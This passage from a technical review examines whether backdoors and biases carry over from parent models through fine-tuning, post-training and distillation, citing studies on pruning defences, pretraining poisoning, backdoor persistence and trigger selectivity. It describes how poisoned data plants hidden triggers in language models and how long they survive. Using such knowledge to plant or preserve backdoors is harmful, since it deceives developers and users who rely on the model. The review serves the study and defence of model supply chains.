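ReMoS looks for large weights that the new task rarely uses. It runs the new training data through the parent and counts how often each neuron's output exceeds a threshold. A weight's coverage is the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects. ReMoS ranks the weights from lowest to highest, once by coverage and once by absolute size, and subtracts the size rank from the coverage rank. In a network with ten weights, one ranked ninth for coverage and second for size scores 7 and stays. One ranked second for coverage and tenth for size scores −8, so ReMoS sets it to zero and lets fine-tuning relearn it.

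A large weight matters to the parent, but if the new data seldom activates it, fine-tuning is unlikely to correct any fault in it. The choice of which weights to discard makes a big difference. Pruning the smallest 80 percent of weights reduced the inheritance of an image backdoor only from 73 to 63 percent, whereas ReMoS cut it by 86 percent.

SeaM searches for the relevant weights instead of scoring them once. It gives every weight an on-off switch and minimises

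loss on the new task + α × share of weights switched on

where α sets how strongly it favours removal. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so SeaM attaches a continuous relevance score to each one, keeps the weight if the score is positive, and adjusts the scores with an approximate gradient. It trains a new head at the same time but leaves the surviving weights unchanged until fine-tuning begins. In the inheritance tests, SeaM removed about half the weights of both networks. ReMoS removed only 10 percent from ResNet-18 and 3 percent from ResNet-50, which Qi and colleagues think explains the difference in defects.

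Only ReMoS has results for language models. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. It reduced the inheritance of two kinds of backdoor by an average of 50 and 61 percent, and the inheritance of adversarial weaknesses by 40 percent. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 percent.

The results varied widely around these averages. In one BERT test the backdoor's rate dropped from 96 to 22 percent, but in one RoBERTa test it dropped only from 97 to 86 percent. Qi and colleagues tested SeaM only on convolutional image networks, though they argue that its principle applies more widely. Neither study covered models that generate text, so they provide little evidence of how well this approach would work on a chatbot.

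### Backdoors in models that generate text

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers (often with a method called DPO), and then reinforcement learning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier work in which backdoors from pretraining survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO, even when only 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

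Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed such a backdoor through all three stages. They pretrained models on partly poisoned data and used only clean data afterwards. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the planted behaviour. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the attack succeeded on 92.0 percent of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. For another trigger, a rare string of characters, the rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent.

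Control models pretrained without the poisoned data never produced the backdoor behaviour. Larger models retained more of it. With the more successful trigger, the final rate was 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion weights and 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion. The rates were low right after pretraining and rose only after supervised fine-tuning taught the models the chat format. A test of the parent alone could therefore have missed a backdoor that was clear in the derived model.

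Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors faded much more. They put backdoors into finished models and then trained the models on clean programming tasks. Supervised fine-tuning cut the backdoors' success rate from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 percent. Further supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model.

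Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how they counted successes, since Zhan and colleagues made one attempt per prompt. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, about 93 percent of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. This comparison is rough because real prompts vary in difficulty. Still, a low success rate per attempt can matter for a system that receives the trigger many times.

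Zhan and colleagues extend the linear case to explain why backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. Let L be the model's loss on the backdoor behaviour, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Let g_b be the gradient of L, g_c the gradient of the clean training loss, and η the learning rate. One clean training step then changes L by approximately −η g_b·g_c. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor roughly unchanged. If their dot product is negative, L rises and the backdoor weakens. In their experiments, backdoors lasted longer when they started out stronger and when the gradients conflicted less.

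The calculation suggests that clean training should work best against a backdoor when both concern the same behaviour. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a consistent result, in which clean DPO training on harmless answers deactivated a backdoor that came from poisoned examples of refusals in supervised fine-tuning. DPO on similar data had almost no effect on the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' models, probably because that backdoor concerned computer commands, which have little to do with such data.

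Fine-tuning a model on the right behaviour does not always remove a backdoor. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three different backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests. Further fine-tuning on refusals lowered the backdoors' success rates from 84 to 58 percent, 93 to 88 percent and 78 to 24 percent.

The researchers' own defence lowered the rates to 1, 7 and 2 percent. It adds a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the original, unknown backdoor, apparently because backdoors with the same aim change the model's internal activity in similar ways. But the defender has to know that aim, because the defence did not reliably remove the original backdoor when the added one had a different aim.

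Further training on general clean data weakens a backdoor slowly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Every version of the backdoor started with a success rate near 100 percent, but the versions faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned and clean data. One version faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps, so a backdoor's initial strength and early decline don't reliably show how much of it will remain.

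## Do a parent's biases survive fine-tuning on balanced data?

Unlike backdoors, which attackers plant on purpose, most biases enter a parent by accident, through pictures or text that nobody checked. A developer who suspects a bias can choose fine-tuning data that does not support it. For example, the conservation group could photograph all its animals on bare ground, or photograph foxes and badgers equally often in snow. Neither dataset links snow with foxes, but only the one with snow exposes errors that training can correct.

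### Planted and natural biases in image classifiers

Salman and colleagues tried both kinds of data. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. They trained a ResNet-18 on this altered collection, then adapted it to new tasks, such as recognising flowers, aircraft and food, using training pictures without squares. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test pictures that the derived model gets wrong once they add the square. A square can cause some mistakes by hiding part of the picture, so they compared these models with others adapted from a parent trained on unaltered ImageNet.

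Models adapted from the altered parent were consistently more sensitive to the square when the encoder was frozen, and somewhat more sensitive after full fine-tuning. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the parent more sensitive but had no clear effect on the adapted models. A developer therefore can't use the strength of this kind of bias in the parent to estimate how much of it will transfer.

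Salman and colleagues then added squares to the new training data too, spread evenly across the classes. This removed the bias when they trained all the layers. When they froze the encoder, some of the bias remained, presumably because the encoder did not fully separate the square from the features the new head needed.

Their other experiments used more natural features. They trained a parent to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats, then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal with no people in them. The derived model was still highly sensitive to people, whether or not the encoder was frozen during fine-tuning.

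Another parent learned to label faces as young or old from 10,000 photographs, in which 80 percent of the old faces were men and 80 percent of the young faces were women. Salman and colleagues adapted it using 10,000 other faces, half young and half old. They tried sets with only women, with 80 percent women, and with equal numbers of women and men in each age group. In every case the derived model was more sensitive to gender than one adapted from a balanced parent, and again this held with and without freezing.

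The last test involved biases that nobody had planted or amplified. A standard ImageNet model is biased towards predicting "tennis ball" for pictures with a yellow circle and "chainlink fence" for pictures with a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as ships and frogs, has neither class, but overlaying either pattern on its pictures heavily skewed the predictions of models adapted from ImageNet towards a particular class. Models trained from scratch on the same CIFAR-10 pictures were unaffected, so the bias came from the parent.

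### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They deliberately biased a parent by training a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, the celebrity face dataset that Salman and colleagues also used. They trained three control parents to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead.

Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned every layer of each parent on 1,024 faces to recognise one of eleven other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute in whom the model wrongly detects it. The gender-trained parent led to more bias than the worst control for four of the eleven attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

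They isolated three factors that affect how much bias transfers:

- **Correlation** is the link between gender and the attribute in the new data, measured by the share of women among the faces that have the attribute. When the link is strong, gender is a useful clue in the new task as well, so fine-tuning does less to weaken the parent's reliance on it.
- **Salience** is how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. To measure it, Wang and Russakovsky trained a model on faces where the two always coincided, then tested it on faces where they did not. Glasses are easy to learn and a slightly open mouth is hard. Attributes that are harder to learn than gender were more prone to inherited bias.
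- **Sample size** is the number of fine-tuning pictures. The gap between the gender-trained parent and the control closed at about 512 pictures for earrings, but only at about 4,096 for eyebags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender.

The effects of correlation and salience were both statistically significant, but the estimates come from only 22 observations of eleven attributes. The estimated effect of correlation was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.85.

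More data did not always narrow the gap between the two parents. In a test on photographs of everyday scenes, where the objects were strongly linked to gender, the gap grew when the number of pictures rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that the data was so skewed that relying on gender remained useful.

They then changed the make-up of the fine-tuning data while keeping its size at 1,024 faces. The table gives their results for eyebags with MoCo, a public encoder pretrained without labels. AUC measures accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

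| Women among training faces with eyebags | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test data) | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A difference of −0.46 would arise if the model wrongly detected eyebags in 50 percent of men without them and 4 percent of women without them. Raising the share of women from 20 to 30 percent reduced the difference by about two-fifths without reducing accuracy. Developers who cannot collect more pictures can give the existing ones different weights in training, but the same shift then reduced the difference less, from −0.45 to −0.34.

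These figures measure the model's total bias, not just the part it inherited. A model trained on data in which 80 percent of the faces with eyebags are men can learn to associate eyebags with men, whatever its parent. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from weakening this newly learned association, and the experiment does not separate that from any reduction in inherited bias.

A parent can also pass on the effects of gaps in its training data. ImageNet's pictures come mostly from the richer parts of the world. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet parent on 128 pictures of household objects, 10 percent of them from Dollar Street, a more geographically diverse collection. It reached 8.4 percent accuracy on Dollar Street, compared with 13.1 percent for a parent pretrained on diverse pictures. Raising the share of Dollar Street pictures to 20 percent lifted the ImageNet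 parent's accuracy to 21.7 percent, so using a few more Dollar Street pictures in fine-tuning helped more than switching to the diverse parent.

### Is layer freezing the explanation?

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. But Salman and colleagues also ran their experiments with all layers trained, so this explanation can be checked against their results.

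| Parent's bias | What the new data contained | Only the head trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Bias remained | Bias remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares spread evenly across classes | Some bias remained | Bias removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Old men, young women | Women only, half of them old | Bias remained | Bias remained |
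| Old men, young women | Equal numbers of each gender and age group | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Yellow circles and chain patterns | CIFAR-10, with no tennis-ball or fence class | Bias remained | Bias remained |

Freezing explains the result with evenly spread squares, but not the cases where the bias survived full fine-tuning. In most of those, the new data lacked the feature, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct, as with the linear classifier that never saw a yellow square. Wang and Russakovsky's face data always included both men and women, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct. This difference in the data explains more of the disagreement than freezing does.

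It does not explain the face experiment with equal numbers of men and women. Every layer in that experiment was free to change, and the 10,000 faces were more than twice as many as Wang and Russakovsky had needed for eyebags. One possible reason is that Salman and colleagues' parent had already learned the same task, judging age, with gender as a cue, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's parent had learned only gender and had to learn the new attribute from the fine-tuning data.

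The networks and training also differed. Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18, which kept more of the yellow-square bias under full fine-tuning than the other architectures they tried. Wang and Russakovsky used the larger ResNet-50 and searched for the best learning rate and weight decay. Neither team varied these factors separately on the balanced faces, so the cause is uncertain.

### Retraining only the last layer

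Training a new head on balanced data is often enough to overcome bias, even when the earlier layers stay frozen, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on skewed data in the usual way, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of label and misleading cue was equally common.

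One of their tasks, Waterbirds, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training data has 3,498 landbirds on land but only 184 on water, and the waterbirds are similarly skewed towards water. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst group.

| Task | Misleading cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 75% | 93% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 47% | 88% |
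| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 66% | 75% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 56% | 70% |

Average accuracy fell by about 1 to 5 percentage points. The method works because the encoder has usually learned the useful features along with the misleading ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on data in which the background matched the bird every time. It classified only 38 percent of the worst group correctly because the old head gave the background too much weight. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it classified 94 percent correctly.

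They also corrected a standard ImageNet encoder that they had not trained on the new task. A head trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds relied less on the background than one trained on the original pictures. ImageNet models' preference for texture over shape was harder to correct. On pictures where the two conflicted, retraining the head raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21 to 34 percent, while training a whole network on pictures stripped of their normal texture raised it to 81 percent.

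The benefit of last-layer retraining depends mainly on how balanced the retraining data is. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both training stages from 1:20 to 1:1. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the data in the first stage. Earlier studies had reported improvements even when the retraining data was as skewed as the original. Hill and colleagues traced those improvements to steps that had indirectly improved the balance, such as equalising the classes or giving more weight to examples the first model got wrong.

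On the sentence-comparison task, however, Hill and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst group fell as group sizes approached a 1:1 ratio. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested balanced last-layer retraining on medical images and found that it could help the worst group but still left the models susceptible to spurious correlations.

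Freezing an encoder therefore does not by itself preserve a bias, provided the encoder keeps the misleading cue separate from the useful features.

### Does bias in a pretrained language model predict bias in the task model?

Researchers usually call the bias they measure in a pretrained language model intrinsic, and the bias in a finished application extrinsic. In 2022, Steed and colleagues introduced the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that intrinsic bias carries over into extrinsic bias. If the hypothesis is true, developers can make many applications fairer by correcting the bias in a single parent model.

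The early evidence was mostly negative. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network. It measured their intrinsic bias with WEAT, which tests whether words for one group lie closer than words for another to words on a topic such as careers. It compared these scores with unequal error rates in applications for several tasks and languages. The scores and the inequality in error rates rose together only in very restricted settings, and often had no relationship or a negative one.

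Another approach is to reduce the parent's bias and see whether the derived models improve. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) did this before fine-tuning models for four tasks, including detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies, and found that correcting the parent could make the derived models fairer. But *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), which also used biographies, found that such corrections had little effect and that bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the derived models.

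Some of the disagreement comes from how bias is measured. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models to predict occupations from biographies. Their bias on this task correlated strongly with one variant of WEAT but less with CrowS-Pairs, a popular test that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias on a task explained only 2.5 percent of the variation when the researchers computed it on a different dataset.

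*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) revisited the negative 2020 study, using the same words to measure bias in the embeddings and in the applications. It found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for hate speech. Matching the measures more closely therefore resolves only part of the dispute.

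Intrinsic bias can also fail to predict decisions within a single model. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current language models with Chilean surnames, some of them elite. When forced to guess, seven of the eight rated people with elite surnames as significantly more likely to have high status than people with common ones. The models then scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, and the surnames had almost no effect. The strength of a model's association did not reliably predict its bias in decisions. The correlation was 0.20, which could easily be due to chance with only eight models. So when a parent's associations fail to predict a derived model's decisions, fine-tuning may not be the reason.

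Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, avoided this problem by using one measure throughout. They gave models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. An occupation's bias score is how much more often the model chooses it when the pronoun is male than when the pronoun is female. They mainly studied prompting, which adapts a model through instructions or examples in its input without changing its weights. The scores before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models.

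They also compared two pretrained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, the correlation was 0.99 and the average size of the bias fell from 41 to 34 percent. For Falcon 40B, the correlation was 0.98 and the average fell from 31 to 29 percent. The correlation can stay high while the bias shrinks because it measures only whether the pattern stays the same. If four occupations scored +40, +20, −20 and −40 before fine-tuning and half as much afterwards, the correlation would be 1.

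This result is compatible with the early negative ones because it answers a different question. The earlier studies mostly tested whether a more biased parent leads to a more biased application. Sivakumar and colleagues tested whether a model associates the same occupations with the same gender before and after adaptation. They also did not compare the adapted models with a different parent as a control. The models' biases largely matched real differences between the numbers of men and women in each job, which any large collection of text is likely to reflect. The biases of an instruction-tuned Mistral might therefore correlate well with those of a pretrained Falcon too, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes.

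*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* provides such a control for cognitive biases. After the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, models that shared a parent still resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. Repeating the training with three random seeds changed the size of some biases considerably. But for two biases where the original fine-tuned models leaned in opposite directions, most models kept the direction associated with their parent after the swap.

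Biases that come from pretraining may also be harder to train away. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* found deep biases, which survive reframing and more often match the parent's answer, on 9.8 percent of questions in the pretrained model and 12.6 percent after all the later training. The share of questions with shallow biases rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent.

Further fine-tuning for more varied answers reduced deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. Part of that gap may exist because shallow biases were much more common before this fine-tuning, so there were more to remove. These biases concern harmless choices, such as naming a popular butterfly, and may behave differently from prejudice about people.

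Later training can change both the size and the direction of the social bias that a test finds. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews work in which instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while the pretrained models showed much weaker effects. It also describes cases in which training on human preferences reduced openly expressed bias but left implicit bias in place. In one case, models showed little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but substantial prejudice when the text was written in African American English. A developer who tests only with explicit questions could therefore wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed a bias.

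## What does a student take from its teacher in distillation?

Unlike a fine-tuned model, a distilled student gets none of its teacher's weights, so a bias or backdoor in the teacher can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. How much the student inherits depends on the form of those outputs and on the inputs the developer chooses.

### Temperature and the loss

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form. The student trains to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on a set of inputs called the transfer set.

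The probabilities of the wrong answers are useful too. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot. Such ratios contain much of what the teacher has learned about similarity. A confident teacher, however, gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide each logit vᵢ by a temperature T before turning it into a probability:

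pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Suppose the conservation group's large animal sorter receives a picture of a badger in snow and computes logits of 4 for badger, 2 for fox and 0 for deer.

| | Badger | Fox | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The higher temperature keeps the order of the answers but doubles the probability of "fox". The student trains at the same temperature, then runs at temperature 1 after training.

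If the transfer pictures have labels, the usual loss mixes two terms:

loss = a × CE + (1 − a) × T² × KL

CE, the cross-entropy with the correct label, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that label at temperature 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. It is zero when p and q match. The weight a balances the two terms, and the factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures.

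Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that minimizing this cross-entropy also minimizes the KL divergence. The cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, and the student cannot change that entropy. If an untrained student gives each animal a probability of one third, the cross-entropy at temperature 2 is 1.10, of which 0.83 is the teacher's entropy and 0.27 is the KL divergence.

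Before multiplying by T², the gradient of this term with respect to each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. For the untrained student, it is −0.17 for badger, 0.04 for fox and 0.12 for deer, so training pushes the deer score down almost three times as hard as the fox score. Training on the plain label "badger" would push both down equally.

A bias can pass to the student in this way even if the teacher never gives a wrong answer. Suppose the teacher's logits for the same badger on bare ground are 4, 0 and 0. At temperature 2, the probability of fox is then 0.11, compared with 0.24 in snow. The teacher labels both pictures correctly, but a student trained to match its probabilities also learns to give fox a higher probability in snow.

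In Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when trained on the labels alone, but only 74 when it also matched the large network's probabilities at temperature 20. Even with every 3 removed from the transfer set, the student recognised 877 of the 1,010 test 3s. Raising a single constant that had made it answer "3" too rarely increased that to 98.6 percent. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had evidently conveyed what a 3 looks like.

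A student can therefore still learn something about an input left out of the transfer set. But the digit 3 shares curves with an 8 or a 5, whereas a backdoor's trigger usually has little in common with ordinary inputs, so the teacher's answers to those inputs should reveal much less about the trigger.

### Distilling a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers can use these outputs in several ways.

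| Form of distillation | Who writes the training text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Matching logits | Usually the teacher or a person | Probabilities for all tokens, or for the likeliest few |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | The text alone |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probabilities for the student's text |

A student can be trained on answers the teacher generated, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This works even when the teacher is available only as an online service, and the two models don't need to share a vocabulary. Training the student to match the teacher's logits gives it more information per token, including how much probability the teacher gave to other tokens.

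Both of these forms usually train the student on text it didn't write. In use, the student has to continue from its own words, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an answer and the teacher score it. In a simple version, the signal for each token is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.2, the signal is −1.1, and training makes that token less likely.

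This signal does not indicate which token would have been better. Song and Zheng note that the student gets little direct correction towards a token the teacher prefers if the student almost never writes it. The student may therefore pick up a rare habit of the teacher less easily from this simple version than from the teacher's own text.

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. The forward version, used in the loss above, penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. The reverse version penalises it for writing text to which the teacher gives low probability. Song and Zheng give the example of a teacher whose probabilities form two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward KL produces a broad peak that covers both of the teacher's peaks, while reverse KL produces a narrow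 peak over one of them.

### A student with two parents

Few developers distil a language model into a student with random initial weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Meta's pretrained Llama-3.1-8B for two to three passes over 800,000 examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The much larger DeepSeek-R1 generated the examples, so the student has two parents, Llama through its starting weights and DeepSeek-R1 through its training data.

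For the base model, this is fine-tuning, so flaws in Llama's weights can survive it, and a developer who checks only the teacher would miss them. DeepSeek trained five more students on the same examples, four based on Qwen models and one on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. All six students have the same teacher but could inherit different behaviour from their base models.

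Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, traced the influence of a distilled model's two parents, the teacher and the original base model, sentence by sentence. They gave distilled models difficult science and mathematics questions, then computed the probability that each parent and the distilled model gave to every sentence of the answer, given the text before it. A sentence's probability was the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so a two-token sentence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6.

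They sorted the sentences into four groups:

- **Shared** sentences had nearly the same probability in all three models.
- **Teacher** sentences were clearly more likely under the teacher than under the base model.
- **Student** sentences were clearly more likely under the base model than under the teacher.
- **Boosted** sentences were about equally likely under both parents, but distillation had changed their probability, usually upwards.

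On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the output. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned their answer. These sentences appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. In the two smaller models, boosted sentences appeared more often in wrong answers, so distillation can strengthen unhelpful behaviour that the base model already had.

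A follow-up experiment supports the link between teacher sentences and accuracy. When the teacher had given several answers to a question, Liu and colleagues trained the student on the one with the most teacher sentences. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than when they chose an answer at random. The labels are still only a rough guide to where a sentence came from. A sentence to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the base model does could be typical of reasoning models in general, and the student might have learned it from any other teacher of that kind.

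Imitating a teacher's text can also change how a student processes text internally. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on reasoning written by a Qwen-based model. After training, the student's attention heads focused more on the same key sentences as the teacher's. The experiment compared the student before and after training, so it does not show whether reasoning from a different teacher would have had the same effect.

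Students built from different base models may also inherit the same habits from a common teacher. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that the wording of the first sentence of reasoning affected refusals in broadly similar ways in two students of DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen.

### Did the student inherit its backdoor or learn it?

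Besides its two parents, a student can get a backdoor from transfer data that contains the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) separated the teacher's contribution from that of the data. They planted backdoors in teachers with 3 to 4 billion weights from three model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3). The trigger was a rare two-letter string that made the teacher answer an ordinary request with a fixed sentence of refusal. During training, the string appeared at a random place in the request for half of the teachers and always at the end for the other half.

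Each teacher then had a smaller student from the same family, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. The transfer set contained 3,000 prompts, of which 150 carried the trigger. Sumit and colleagues compared students trained in up to three ways:

- The distilled student learned from the teacher's text and probabilities. Its loss gave equal weight to cross-entropy on the text and KL divergence at temperature 2.
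- The text-only student learned from the teacher's text without the probabilities. The researchers trained this version only for two of the six combinations of family and trigger position.
- The no-teacher student learned from answers written by people, with the fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts.

The no-teacher student is the control model. If it has the backdoor too, the poisoned examples were enough to teach it.

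A high attack success rate would not show that a student had learned the same backdoor as its teacher, since it might refuse whenever a request contains any odd string. The researchers therefore also tested six control strings of the same length, and defined selectivity as

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆)/6

where A is the share of requests with the real trigger that produce the refusal, and C₁ to C₆ are the shares for the control strings. A model that refuses only on the real trigger scores 1, and a model that treats all the strings alike scores 0.

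The Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96 percent of requests with the trigger and 51 percent of requests with a control string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16 and 19 percent respectively, a selectivity of −0.03. The students refused both kinds of request slightly more often than unaltered requests (12 percent), but did not distinguish the trigger from a control string.

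The table shows the average selectivity over three training runs.

| Family | Trigger position in training | Teacher | Distilled student | No-teacher student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen | End | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | Random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama | End | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma | End | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

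With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. The teacher added only 0.02 to selectivity in Llama and 0.03 in Gemma, and in each family the difference was clearly above zero in just one of the three runs. Someone who compared only the teacher with the distilled student would have found a strong backdoor in both and concluded that the student had inherited it.

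The Qwen students needed their teachers but did not copy the backdoor exactly. The teachers refused 99 percent of requests, whether they ended in the real trigger or a control string. The students were much more selective, refusing 95 percent of requests with the real trigger and 44 percent of those with a control string. The Llama students' selectivity was also largely unrelated to their teachers'. It was about 0.91 in all three runs, while the teachers' ranged from 0.09 to 0.61.

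The teacher contributed more when triggers were placed randomly (0.16 in Llama and 0.44 in Gemma). This may be because 150 examples are easy to learn from when the trigger is always in the same position but not when its position varies, an explanation that Sumit and colleagues suggest but did not test.

Selectivity can fall because a student fails to learn the backdoor or because it learns a broader one. The Qwen students with random triggers mostly failed to learn it. The Gemma students with random triggers learned a broader one: they still refused 79 percent of triggered requests, but their refusal rate on control strings was 26 percent, compared with 14 percent for their teachers.

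With the Qwen teacher and the trigger at the end, the text-only students reached a selectivity of 0.398, about three-quarters of the way from the no-teacher student to the fully distilled one. Both the text-only and the no-teacher students were trained on the same fixed refusal for the triggered prompts, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers, none of which concerned the trigger. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model can fit text from its own model family more easily than text written by people, which leaves more capacity for learning the 150 poisoned examples.

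If so, even this part of the teacher's effect isn't inheritance of the backdoor, because a clean teacher's text could have helped just as much. A further control could test this by training a student on ordinary answers from an unpoisoned copy of the same Qwen model, with the same 150 poisoned examples added.

The transfer data also determined where the trigger worked. The Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also refused 44, 84 and 89 percent of requests, depending on the run, when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 percent of requests with the trigger in the middle, but 85 to 88 percent with it at the end. The no-teacher students behaved the same way. A tester who tried the trigger only in the middle would have wrongly concluded that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

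A backdoor in a student therefore does not prove that the teacher passed it on. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, trying the trigger in several positions, and training a student on the same data without the teacher. Vetting the teacher would not have protected the Llama and Gemma students from someone who could add poisoned prompts and answers to their training data.

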